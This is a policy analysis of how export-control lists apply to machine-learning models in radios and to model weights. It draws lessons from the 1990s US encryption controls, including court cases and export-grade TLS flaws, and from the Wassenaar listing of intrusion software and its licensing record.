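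A radio that recognises signals with hand-programmed tests would match b.5 in the same way as one that uses a neural network. The entry has a figure for channels and a figure for switching time, with a technical note on how to measure the latter, but nothing on how often the radio must be right or how many kinds of signal it must recognise. A classifier that is right 98% of the time therefore appears to count the same as one that is right half the time. The entry also does not define "identify", so it is unclear whether a label such as a modulation type is enough to identify a signal.

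The four conditions together probably singled out specialised receivers when few radios could meet any of them. A modern software-defined radio can have thousands of channels, fast switching and automatic scanning as ordinary features, so identification is the only condition that still separates listed radios from unlisted ones.

Whether b.3 covers the set's frequency hopping depends partly on the ratio of its hopping band to its channel width. The band is 2,000 kHz wide and each channel is 25 kHz wide, so the ratio is 80. Widening the band to 2,500 kHz would raise the ratio to 100 and bring the set under b.3, unless the maker also cut its power to one watt or less. The same numbers apply whether a fixed table or a learned model picks the next frequency. Paragraph b.2 comes closer to describing a task suited to machine learning, since it covers radios that predict the best frequencies and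 data rates for themselves. But it also requires a powerful amplifier, which no handheld set has. It may therefore cover a large station with a mediocre hand-written predictor but not a small radio with an excellent learned one.

The interference entry is unusual because the technology is controlled more strictly than the product. A radio that uses "adaptive techniques" of any kind to suppress interference by more than 15 decibels (a factor of about 32 in power) in the covered frequency band is subject only to anti-terrorism controls. The technology for developing or producing it falls under 5E001.c.4.c, in the strictest national security column. Neither entry applies above 87.5 MHz, so they would not cover the neural receiver for 5G networks described earlier, which works at much higher frequencies, however well it separates overlapping signals.

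New software alone could not add direction finding to this set, because one antenna can't reliably show where a signal comes from. On a radio with several antennas, a learned model could estimate the bearing from small differences between the signals they receive. The maker would then have to check how much bandwidth the set takes in at once and the shortest signal it can locate. If the model needed five milliseconds of signal, the set would stay outside 5A001.e, but a later version that needed only half a millisecond could bring the same set under that entry.

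Adding encrypted speech would bring the radio under 5A002, since communication is its main function. The mass-market exemption might apply if the radio were sold openly at a published price, but not if customers had to ask for a quotation. Exporters of products that remain in 5A002 can often use a licence exception for encryption. Paragraph 5A002.e separately covers radios that use cryptography to generate their frequency-hopping codes, but not a learned model that merely avoids busy channels.

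The phrase "specially designed" helps the exporter in b.5's exclusion for civil cellular radios. BIS does not apply the usual releases when the phrase appears in an exemption. A manufacturer of 5G equipment could therefore include a signal classifier without needing a licence under b.5, but the maker of the handheld set would need one.

An exporter in Germany would get much the same answer for b.5. But the US added 5A991 to its own list, so the radio would be unlisted in the EU if it had no classifier.

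### The model as a separate export

A maker may also send the trained model abroad without the device, for instance to a factory or a research partner, or as an update. Its classification then depends on whether it is "software" or "technology", and the legal definitions do not settle this. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines software as programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a program uses. The list gives "models" and "algorithms" as examples of the forms technology can take, but "models" appears next to blueprints and plans, so the drafters may have had engineering models in mind. BIS placed the weights of the largest AI models under technology when it wrote entry 4E091.

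If the radio's signal classifier counts as software, it fits paragraph c of 5D001 well because it provides a function of listed equipment. If its weights count as technology, the main entry is 5E001.a, which excludes know-how for operating such equipment. A factory that installs the weights in new radios arguably needs them for production, but a customer who loads them into a radio already in the field may only be operating it. An exporter who sent the weights together with the program that runs them would have little room to argue for the exclusion, since the package would be software.

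In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann suggests that exporters apply the tests to AI by looking for signs of a controlled purpose at each stage of development, from setting the model's goals and preparing the data to choosing the learning method and training. Raw data does not give anyone a capability by itself, but as people select, label, reduce and add to it, the data set reflects more clearly what they want the model to do. The exporter can then use the training data and the finished weights to judge how far the model enables a listed function or performance level. Brockmann also looks at whether adding the model to a system creates a high potential for misuse, for example to violate human rights.

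By this method, the Vision Pro's hand-tracking model would be EAR99 on its own. It learns from videos of hands, and hand tracking is not a listed function. The model contains no encryption, so it does not fall under 5D992.c either. A voice-separation model trained on dinner-table conversations would also be EAR99. But if it were trained on covert recordings of strangers, made from a distance and labelled by speaker, that would be evidence that it belonged in 5D980, which covers software primarily useful for secret interception. The network's design might be the same in both cases, so the training data would be the better guide.

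Nearly every stage of building the radio classifier after the first produces signs that export controls apply. The network design may come from image recognition, and neither it nor a raw recording of the airwaves is specific to identifying signals. Once engineers have cut the recording into pieces, labelled each with the type of transmitter and added examples of rare types for the model to learn, the data set has little use beyond identifying signals. The weights supply the one function that separates a listed radio from an unlisted one, so under American rules they would have properties "peculiarly responsible" for that function.

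The classifier may still qualify for a release. If the maker had first sold it in a scanner that takes two milliseconds to change channel, too slow for b.5 to cover, it might qualify in the same way as the battery pack described earlier. Another release covers software that its developers intended from the start for both listed and unlisted products. Even with a release, the classifier may still be controlled, because 5D001 also covers software "modified" for a listed use. A release for one version would not necessarily extend to the next. For hardware, BIS treats a new version that changes a product's basic performance as still in development until that version goes into production. If the same reasoning applies to models, retraining the classifier to recognise more transmitters could reopen the question of whether it qualifies.

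Interference suppression shows how "required" applies to a numerical threshold. BIS explains the term with a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400 MHz or more, so only D and E are "required". Similarly, a company might take a published network that suppresses interference by 12 decibels, a factor of about 16, and retrain it on its own recordings to reach 18 decibels, a factor of about 63. The published network is like methods A to C. The recordings and retraining procedure took the radio past the 15-decibel threshold, so they are the likely candidates for control under 5E001.c.4.c. If the company had trained a smaller model that reached only 14 decibels, the same kind of recordings and the same procedure would not have been "required".

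SIPRI's method works best for specialised models. Many arms producers, Brockmann notes, collect and label their own training data or commission a proprietary data set, which leaves evidence of the model's purpose. The method works less well for off-the-shelf models built for many uses, which military systems may also use. A general speech model could go into a tourist's headset or an interrogator's, and its training data would not show which. Brockmann accepts that controls cannot cover every transfer of such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. The method also cannot help where the list has no relevant control. It gives a fairly clear answer for the radio because b.5 happens to mention identifying signals.

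The cases in between may depend on whether exporters can document what the developers intended. These documents can include marketing plans and contracts, according to BIS. A company that trained its classifier from scratch can keep them. Many companies instead download a model and retrain it for a few days, and they may know little about why its original developers chose their data.

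## What happened when governments controlled encryption inside ordinary products?

Encryption spread into ordinary products a generation before machine learning did. In the 1970s it was mostly special hardware for armies, diplomats and banks. By the mid-1990s it was also code inside web browsers, mobile phones and office software, and anyone selling those products abroad had to deal with export controls. For most of the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption from leaving the country, then largely gave up.

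### A weapon with no threshold

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption through its munitions list, alongside tanks and body armour. The entry covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", according to *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1996). It described a function and set no minimum strength, so read literally it included a word processor that could lock a file with a password. The drafters added exceptions for products that used encryption for one narrow job, such as cash machines and pay-television receivers, but each new use might need another exception.

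The controls were meant to protect the US government's ability to eavesdrop. William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, told the court that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets keep information from the US government. Foreigners could have encryption without defeating the controls' purpose, as long as the NSA could break it.

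In 1992 the US government and American software publishers agreed on a short export review for programs sold to the general public. A program could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if it used one of two approved ciphers with a key no longer than 40 bits. Many companies then made separate domestic and export editions. Netscape, whose browser was the most popular at the time, sold Americans a version with a 128-bit key. The export edition also generated a 128-bit key, but it sent 88 of the bits unencrypted at the start of each connection, which left 40 secret.

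### How long 40 bits lasted

An attacker who knows the cipher can try keys until one works. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and on average the attacker finds the right one halfway through, so

average time = 2ᵏ⁻¹ ÷ r,

where r is the number of keys tried per second. At a million keys per second, roughly what a home computer managed in the early 2000s, a 40-bit key takes 6.4 days. A 56-bit key takes about 1,100 years, because 16 extra bits multiply the work by 65,536.

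Attackers with more computers did far better. The 56-bit keys in the table belong to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's own cipher for unclassified data.

| Date | Key | Who broke it, and with what | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit, from Netscape's export browser | Damien Doligez in France, with about 120 workstations and two parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, with about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
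| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, with a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine and nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers | 22 hours |

The first break came three years after the 40-bit agreement and used computers that French research institutes already owned. The 1998 machine tested about 90 billion keys per second, so it could have tested every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

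A higher limit on key length would have delayed the problem by a few years at most. Adding a bit to a key costs a manufacturer almost nothing and doubles the attacker's work. The 1998 machine would need about 60 billion billion years, on average, to break a 128-bit key. Online shoppers wanted keys that strong, and any key short enough for the NSA to break would soon be breakable by a criminal with rented computers.

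Lotus tried a compromise in 1996. The export edition of its Notes office software used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of those bits in a form that only the NSA could decrypt, so the agency had to guess only 40 bits while everyone else had to guess 64. The compromise depended on foreign customers accepting a product whose encryption was easier for American intelligence to break.

### From the State Department to Commerce

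In November 1996 President Clinton issued Executive Order 13026, which moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Control List. He conceded little to critics who pointed to foreign suppliers, declaring that exports could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad and that courts could not review the facts about foreign availability. He also justified controls on encryption software by what the software could do rather than by any information it conveyed, an argument that mattered in the lawsuits then under way.

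The Commerce Department let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in *key recovery*, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's keys. Few customers wanted it. In September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke DES, a 56-bit cipher, the White House announced that it would drop the condition for 56-bit products. By then, 56-bit encryption gave buyers little protection against a well-funded attacker.

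### A book, a disk and a website

Three Americans, including the engineer Philip Karn, challenged the controls in court. In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which includes printed source code for several ciphers. The department answered within three weeks that it did not control the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a "defense article" and rejected two appeals.

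Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the munitions list, including decisions about individual items. He assumed for the sake of argument that source code was protected speech, but found that the government was restricting the disk for what it could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Such a restriction is lawful if it serves an important interest and is narrow enough. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, but Richey treated this as a foreign policy judgement that belonged to the President. He also found it rational to treat the disk and the book differently, because Karn conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use.

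The extra effort did not stop determined people. In 1997 the American maker of PGP, an email encryption program, lawfully exported its source code as more than 6,000 printed pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned them and released a working international version.

The appeals court sent Karn's case back to the lower court in 1997 because the rules had moved to the Commerce Department, which also refused to exempt the disk from export controls. New rules in January 2000 made the dispute largely pointless before an appeals court had ruled on the substance. Richey's opinion is therefore a trial court's view of regulations that no longer exist.

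Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code counts as speech, the first ruling of its kind according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That December she found the munitions rules an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in August 1997. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, two to one. The majority objected that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and had too few procedural safeguards.

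The court withdrew that opinion less than five months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a short order of 30 September. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case returned to Patel. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer assured her that the regulators did not want researchers to email them every time an algorithm changed. She relied on such assurances to dismiss the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. According to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on a legal blog, the government escaped defeat by softening its rules whenever a court seemed likely to strike them down.

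Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The US Commerce Department treated this as an export unless he took steps to keep foreigners from accessing them. In 1997 it decided that four of his five programs fell under entry 5D002 of its control list. He could send a printed textbook chapter containing code abroad without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled software. A trial judge ruled against Junger because he considered source code more functional than expressive.

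The appeals court for his region, the Sixth Circuit, reversed that decision in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000). The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The First Amendment therefore protects source code, although the government may still regulate it because of what it does. To justify a restriction, the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it directly and materially. This test is harder to meet than Richey's, under which the President's judgement was enough. The judges left open whether national security outweighed Junger's rights and sent the case back for a decision on the new rules.

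Only Junger's case produced an appeals court opinion that still stands. It requires federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee to treat source code as protected speech, but it did not make encryption controls unlawful. In 2001, another appeals court also accepted that code is speech, but it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban was aimed at the program's function.

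### Releasing whatever the public can buy

The Wassenaar Arrangement had a general exemption for software sold to the public, which many members, though not the United States, applied to encryption. In December 1998 the members replaced it with a special rule for encryption, the *Cryptography Note*. They exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits and removed other products with keys of up to 56 bits from the control list. These changes relaxed the rules for American companies, but countries that had freely exported stronger mass-market encryption software now had to control it. Two years later, the members dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products.

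The United States moved faster, and its rules of January 2000 let companies export retail products with keys of any length to nearly every country after a one-time technical review. Programmers could post encryption source code online if they notified the government. Most encryption still formally needed a licence for export to every country except Canada, as the Sixth Circuit noted, but the exceptions had become more important than this requirement.

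Under the munitions list, officials had to decide what the encryption in a phone, a car or a games console was for, or whether its key was too long, and the problem grew with each new product. After the mass-market exemption, they usually only had to ask whether anyone could buy the product off the shelf. A phone qualifies and a diplomatic cipher machine does not, though both may use the same 256-bit cipher.

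This solution gave up most of the original aim. The NSA had worried about foreign targets encrypting their messages, and the exemption releases the products those targets can get most easily, the ones on sale to everyone. Apple can therefore sell its headset almost anywhere under a lightly controlled entry, as the previous section described, even though the US government would have treated its encryption as a munition in 1995.

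Governments kept some control over equipment outside the mass market, such as network hardware for telephone companies and products made to order for a government, and kept the right to refuse exports to embargoed countries. For other products, the United States mainly collected information. From 2010, companies selling mass-market encryption had to register with BIS and send it a yearly list of products. Makers of encryption chips and of products with unpublished ciphers had to request a classification and wait 30 days. BIS abolished registration in 2016 and most of the yearly reports on mass-market products in 2021. Companies still report many other encryption products to BIS and the NSA.

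### Weak encryption that stayed in use

The 40-bit era left flaws in SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that protect web connections. Their designers included *export-grade* options so that American servers could work with the weakened browsers sold abroad. After 2000 hardly anyone needed those options, but many servers kept supporting them.

The 40-bit limit applied to the key that scrambles the data. A browser and a server first agree on that key using *public-key* methods, for which the export limit was 512 bits. One of these methods, RSA, is safe only if nobody can split a large number into its two prime factors. Known mathematical methods do this far faster than guessing, so an attacker does not have to try every 512-bit value.

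Researchers led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at the French institute INRIA discovered the first of the resulting attacks, FREAK, which became public on 3 March 2015. It takes place on the path between browser and server, for example on a café's wireless network:

1. The attacker alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade RSA.
2. The server sends a 512-bit key.
3. The browser never asked for a weak key and should refuse it, but bugs in several major browsers made them accept it.
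4. The attacker factors the 512-bit number and can then read or change the traffic.

The factoring cost about $100 by then, according to Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to see which servers would hand out an export-grade key. When the attack became public, 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates would. The share fell to 6.5% after a week and 1.8% after a year. The websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still accepting export-grade keys on 10 March. An attack also needed a vulnerable browser. About 18% of page loads on the researchers' test site came from one, though Adrian cautions that this sample was biased.

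The second attack, Logjam, followed in May 2015. It targets Diffie–Hellman, a public-key method in which both sides use the same large prime number p and a base g. The server picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p, the remainder when gᵇ is divided by p. The browser does the same with its own secret, and each side combines its secret with the number it receives to get a shared key. An eavesdropper would have to work back from the remainder to b, and most of that work depends only on p. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found that two 512-bit primes accounted for 92% of the popular sites that accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman. After a week of computing on each prime, they could recover the secret for a single connection in a median of 70 seconds.

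Logjam was harder to fix in the browser than FREAK. The server's signature covered the prime but did not indicate whether the connection was export-grade, so an altered exchange looked like an ordinary one with a short prime. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes.

A third attack, DROWN, used SSLv2, a protocol current for about a year in the mid-1990s. SSLv2's export mode sent all but 40 bits of the key unencrypted. If a server still supported SSLv2, or shared its RSA key with one that did, an attacker could use the old protocol to decrypt modern connections.

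| Attack | Made public | Among the million most popular sites | Among servers with trusted certificates | Among all HTTPS servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% | not reported |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 25% | 22% | 33% |

The Logjam figures are from Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), who also found that 14.8% of mail servers using encrypted connections were vulnerable.

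Adrian points out that engineers drafted SSLv3 while Bernstein's lawsuit was under way, and argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had already lifted the rules. That is probably right about the flaw's origin, but by 2015 the rules had been loose for fifteen years, and part of the blame lies with programmers who wrote the bugs and server operators who left old options switched on. The restriction was aimed at foreigners, but it also exposed Americans because both used the same servers.

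### What the controls achieved

Defenders of the controls argued that they delayed the spread of strong encryption. Richey thought Karn could not seriously deny that foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from without the restrictions. A second argument is that most people use software as it comes, and the NSA could easily read traffic from an export browser with a 40-bit key even if its owner could have found something stronger. The controls could therefore work even when foreign products were available, as long as most people did not look for them. How much intelligence this yielded is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it justified the controls.

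The best independent assessment from the period is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Most of the committee's members had clearance for classified briefings. The committee accepted that export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, but found that they had also discouraged its use at home, because companies did not like maintaining separate domestic and export versions. It concluded that the country would gain more than it lost from wider use of encryption. It recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them, starting by making products that used 56-bit DES easy to export. The Electronic Frontier Foundation broke DES two years later, so even a committee that favored looser controls had chosen a limit that was soon outdated.

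Meanwhile, the foreign supply of encryption products grew. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers. Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, recalls receiving a CD of the OpenBSD operating system in Sri Lanka around 2001, along with a T-shirt printed with its Blowfish cipher code, which was written in Germany. But a count of products doesn't show how many people used them, so it doesn't refute the defaults argument. That argument fails only once the strong version is the default everywhere, which happened after 2000.

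### How far the comparison with AI goes

Critics of AI export controls often cite this history. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, argues that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Weeraman sees the old doctrine in the Commerce Department's June 2026 order that Anthropic deny foreign nationals access to its newest models. Adrian had concluded from export-grade encryption that engineers cannot assign cryptography by nationality. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, describes a similar difficulty at Anthropic, which could not sort users by nationality in real time and so shut the models down for everyone.

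The comparison with encryption works well for the AI models inside headsets and radios. These models are small files that anyone can copy, they are becoming common in ordinary products, and companies and universities in many countries can make them. A university laboratory can now train a sound separator with half a million parameters, just as a doctoral student could write a strong cipher in the 1990s. If the United States restricted exports of such a separator, a foreign manufacturer could train its own with recordings and a modest amount of computing.

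The comparison with encryption works less well for the largest AI models. Anyone who can program can turn a published cipher into software for little money, but a frontier model needs a large data centre and skills that few companies have. A licence rule for such models therefore has to cover a handful of firms rather than every programmer, as the old rules did. This difference shrinks after a model is released. Because open-weight models follow the best closed ones closely, a control on the leading models might delay the spread of their capabilities by months, compared with some years for the encryption controls.

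Encryption and AI also differ in what has to stay secret. Cryptographers publish their ciphers because a good one stays safe even when the attacker knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. The value of an AI model lies in its weights, which a company can keep on its own servers while selling access. A company that builds the model into a headset can't do that, because every headset contains a copy of the weights.

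Key length was also an unusually good measure, because officials could calculate from it how long an attacker would need to break the encryption. Even so, the 40-bit threshold failed within three years. A learned signal classifier has no comparable measure. Two networks of the same size can differ greatly in what they recognise, so a limit on model size would be a poorer guide to capability than the 40-bit limit was to secrecy.

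On the other hand, pushing makers to export weaker AI products would do less damage than pushing them to export weak encryption did. A browser with a 40-bit key left its user open to thieves, and the same option later left other people's connections open too, whereas a headset that separates voices badly just works less well. Exporters of AI would probably also have a weaker free speech argument than Junger did. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and hardly anybody reads a file of weights for that purpose.

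The mass-market exemption would be easier to copy for AI than the key-length limit, because it doesn't require measuring anything inside the product. It would also have much the same effect as it did for encryption. A translating headset sold in shops would be exempt from control however good its model was, and mainly the versions that armies order by contract would need a licence.

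## What happened when governments listed intrusion software?

In December 2013, thirteen years after dropping the key-length limit on mass-market encryption, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement extended their control list to spyware, which is software secretly installed on another person's phone or computer to read its contents or take control of it. Its main customers are police forces and intelligence services.

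After the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, pressure for controls grew when reporters found that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments in the region accused of serious human rights abuses (Bromley and Maletta, *Export Controls and Spyware*, 2025). France and Britain, which had been particularly criticized for allowing such sales, each proposed a new entry, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), a think tank. One entry covers systems that monitor internet traffic. The other, which caused nearly all the problems, covers tools for breaking into individual devices. Both added a human rights aim to an arrangement set up to protect regional and international security.

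### Controlling the tools around the program

The second entry works in two steps. The first defines *intrusion software*, and the original text appears in Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*. A program meets the definition if somebody specially designed or modified it to

- avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or
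- defeat a device's protections, such as *sandboxing*, which limits what a program can reach on the device,

and if it also

- extracts data from the device or changes data on it, or
- alters a program's normal path of execution so that it runs instructions from outside.

One item from each pair is enough. A note exempts debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and hypervisors, which run several operating systems on one machine.

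In the second step, the members listed the things around intrusion software and left the software itself uncontrolled.

| Entry | What it covered in 2013 |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed or modified for the same tasks |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software |

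When a company sells spyware to a police force, the export control list covers the console that officers use to run it and the system that installs it, but not the program that ends up on a suspect's phone. The apparent reason, according to Bratus and colleagues, is that security researchers send each other samples of malicious software to learn how to stop it, and controlling the samples would have required them to get licenses. Leaving the program off the list also means that someone who travels abroad with an infected phone is not exporting a listed item.

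The definition of intrusion software, unlike the radio entry 5A001.b.5, contains no numerical thresholds, so whether a program qualifies depends entirely on what it does and what its developers designed it for.

### Defenders who do what attackers do

People who protect computers have to do much of what attackers do, and the wording covered some of their ordinary work.

In security research, a *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a program that uses it. Researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. In Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015), Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, compared exploits to a physicist's experiments. Some researchers have built tools that search a program for flaws and generate an exploit for each dangerous one, so that the program's developers know which to fix first. The exploits would not be controlled,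 but a tool that generates them appears to fall under 4.D.4. Bratus and colleagues argue that this penalises progress, because software improves largely through programmers automating work they used to do by hand.

The technology entry arguably covered vulnerability reports. Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in an American company's router and writes to the company, explaining how an attacker could exploit it. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need a licence to send it. The blogger behind RCE Security feared that applicants would have to give their government the details of the flaw, and that some would decide not to report it. Vulnerabilities and exploits had been unregulated until then, and the entries covered them only by implication, as Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out.

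Penetration testing tools were the clearest case of legitimate products that fit the definition. In *penetration testing*, a client such as a bank hires a firm to break into its network and report the weak points. The firm's tools deliver intrusion software to the bank's computers and control it there, as a spyware system does. The bank has agreed to this, but the definition has no condition about consent.

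Some of the critics' other examples read the definition too broadly. Bratus and colleagues say that Detours, a Microsoft library for intercepting what other programs do, clearly fits it. Programmers use Detours to patch and monitor software, and malware authors use it too. It certainly alters a program's path of execution, but the definition also requires that software be designed to avoid detection or defeat protections, and Microsoft designed Detours for neither purpose. Their example of *hot-patching*, repairing a server's software while it runs, is stronger. Operating systems shuffle the locations of programs in memory as a protection, and a hot-patching tool has to find those locations, so a judge could reasonably say that it defeats the protection.

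They are also right about the exemptions, which name finished products such as debuggers, while the definition describes functions that many products share. A debugger is exempt, but the component inside it that interrupts another program might not be if someone distributes it separately.

Other researchers expected the controls to split an international research community along national lines and push much of its work towards the military. Their prediction depended on governments enforcing the broadest reading of the controls, and nobody yet knew whether they would.

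Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling *exfiltration software* instead, because surveillance only works if the data gets back to whoever is watching. They defined it as software that, without the informed permission of the data's creator, the device's user or its administrator, sends out data it did not create. This definition would not cover the bank's testers, who have the administrator's permission, or a phone app that asks before using the owner's location. The proposal describes spyware better than the 2013 text does, but it would miss a tool that only destroys data or takes over a machine. It also makes control depend on consent, and an exporter cannot always tell in advance whether a customer will ask for it.

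### The American retreat

EU members put the entries into effect at the start of 2015. The United States had asked for views in 2014, and BIS published its proposal the following May in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It was stricter than many companies had expected:

- Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada.
- Almost no licence exceptions would be available, including the one that many of these products had used because they contained encryption.
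- BIS could ask applicants for the source code behind the controlled functions.
- BIS would normally refuse a licence for anything with *rootkit* or *zero-day* capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the manufacturer does not know about.

BIS said the rule covered penetration-testing products, and that the technology entry included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. It promised favourable treatment for American companies' subsidiaries in most countries and for commercial partners in allied ones. It admitted it did not know what impact the rule would have, and asked companies how many extra licences they would need, including for deemed exports to their own foreign employees.

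The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) called the proposed rules "a disaster". BIS then said, in published answers to common questions, that the rules would not control information about a vulnerability and its causes. Bratus (2015) replied in a formal comment that the answers did not fix the rule's breadth or vagueness. In joint comments that July, EFF (2015) argued that the Commerce Department could still write a narrower rule that would address the human rights problem without affecting research and testing tools. Most critics, then, were not asking the government to leave spyware unregulated.

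BIS received almost 300 comments and later sorted the complaints into three groups in *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters found the entries too broad and technically inaccurate. Many objected to the burden of licensing legitimate transactions, and many thought the technology control could cripple security research.

The US normally writes Wassenaar decisions straight into a final rule. In a speech that November, Wolf (2015), the assistant secretary in charge of export controls, explained why the government had asked for comments on this one first. The members had meant to affect only a small number of companies, but his department was not sure people would read the text that way. The comments showed that the impact would be "dramatically greater than originally intended", and he said the government would not go directly to a final rule.

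Instead, American negotiators went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2016 and 2017 to change the text. The members agreed three main changes in December 2017:

1. The entries for equipment and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than the original "operation" and "communication".
2. The technology entry no longer covers information that people exchange for *vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw so that someone can fix it, or for *cyber incident response*, which means dealing with an attack.
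3. The software entry no longer covers products that only provide basic updates and upgrades.

The German researcher can now write to the router company without a licence. The tester's legal position is less certain, because the notes do not explicitly exclude penetration-testing tools or exploits. Bromley and Maletta see signs that some governments use the entry to require licences for the more advanced ones. The omission may be deliberate, since criminals and spies can repurpose a good testing tool.

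The United States adopted the entries in October 2021. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* (2022), more than eight years after the original agreement. BIS settled the last details that May, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022).

The American version depends on a new licence exception, *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports*, or ACE. It frees exports to most countries and then takes some of that freedom back, depending on the customer:

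| Customer | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under US embargo or terrorism controls | No |
| A government body in a country on BIS's lists of security, weapons-proliferation or arms-embargo concerns | No, apart from some incident and disclosure work with Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private customer in a country of national security concern or under a US arms embargo | Only for certain favoured customers, vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
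| Most other customers | Yes |

ACE is also unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission. The 2013 definition did not take the owner's consent into account. Under ACE, an American company can sell a testing product to a software firm in France without a licence, but needs one to sell it to a Chinese ministry. It can't use ACE for the French sale either if it has reason to think the firm will use the product on a rival's network without permission.

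BIS expected the rule to have little effect. In 2020 exporters made 980 shipments, worth $39 million, under the existing list codes that the rule amended. Of these, 120 shipments, worth $1.9 million, went to countries where ACE would not normally be available. BIS had no shipment data for the new codes, so its estimate for them started from all US exports of telecom, computer and information services, worth $55.7 billion. The law firm DLA Piper was less optimistic in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), expecting few transactions to benefit from ACE because it depended so heavily on the facts of each case. Such a rule probably costs exporters more in checking each customer against the conditions than in obtaining licences, and BIS's shipment figures do not measure the cost of checking.

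### Licences, refusals and one revocation

The EU has the longest public record of what happened to applications. Bromley and Maletta collected the figures for 2015 to 2022 from the European Commission's reports. The 2024 application count comes from the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, and the 2023 refusal count comes from the European Commission.

| Year | Licences for intrusion-software systems | Refusals, all cyber-surveillance items |
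|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | not available |
| 2016 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | not available |
| 2019 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 (applications) | 37 |
| 2023 | not available | 20 |
| 2024 | 18 (applications) | fewer than in 2023 |

According to EU figures for 2017, member states refused 13 exports of intrusion-software systems and licensed 16, so they turned down about 45% of the cases they decided. For equipment that intercepts mobile phones, they refused 20 and licensed 168, or about 11% refused. Licensing officers evidently treated intrusion software as more dangerous, and used the power to refuse exports that the list entry gave them.

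The later fall in the refusal rate is harder to interpret. Across all surveillance items, member states refused about 15% of applications they decided in 2017 and 6% in 2023, when they issued 330 licences. Exporters may have stopped applying for sales they expected to lose, or officials may have become more lenient. The categories also changed between those years, and only 14 member states supplied surveillance data for 2022. The figures also do not show how many of the intrusion-software licences were for spyware, since some may have been for testing tools.

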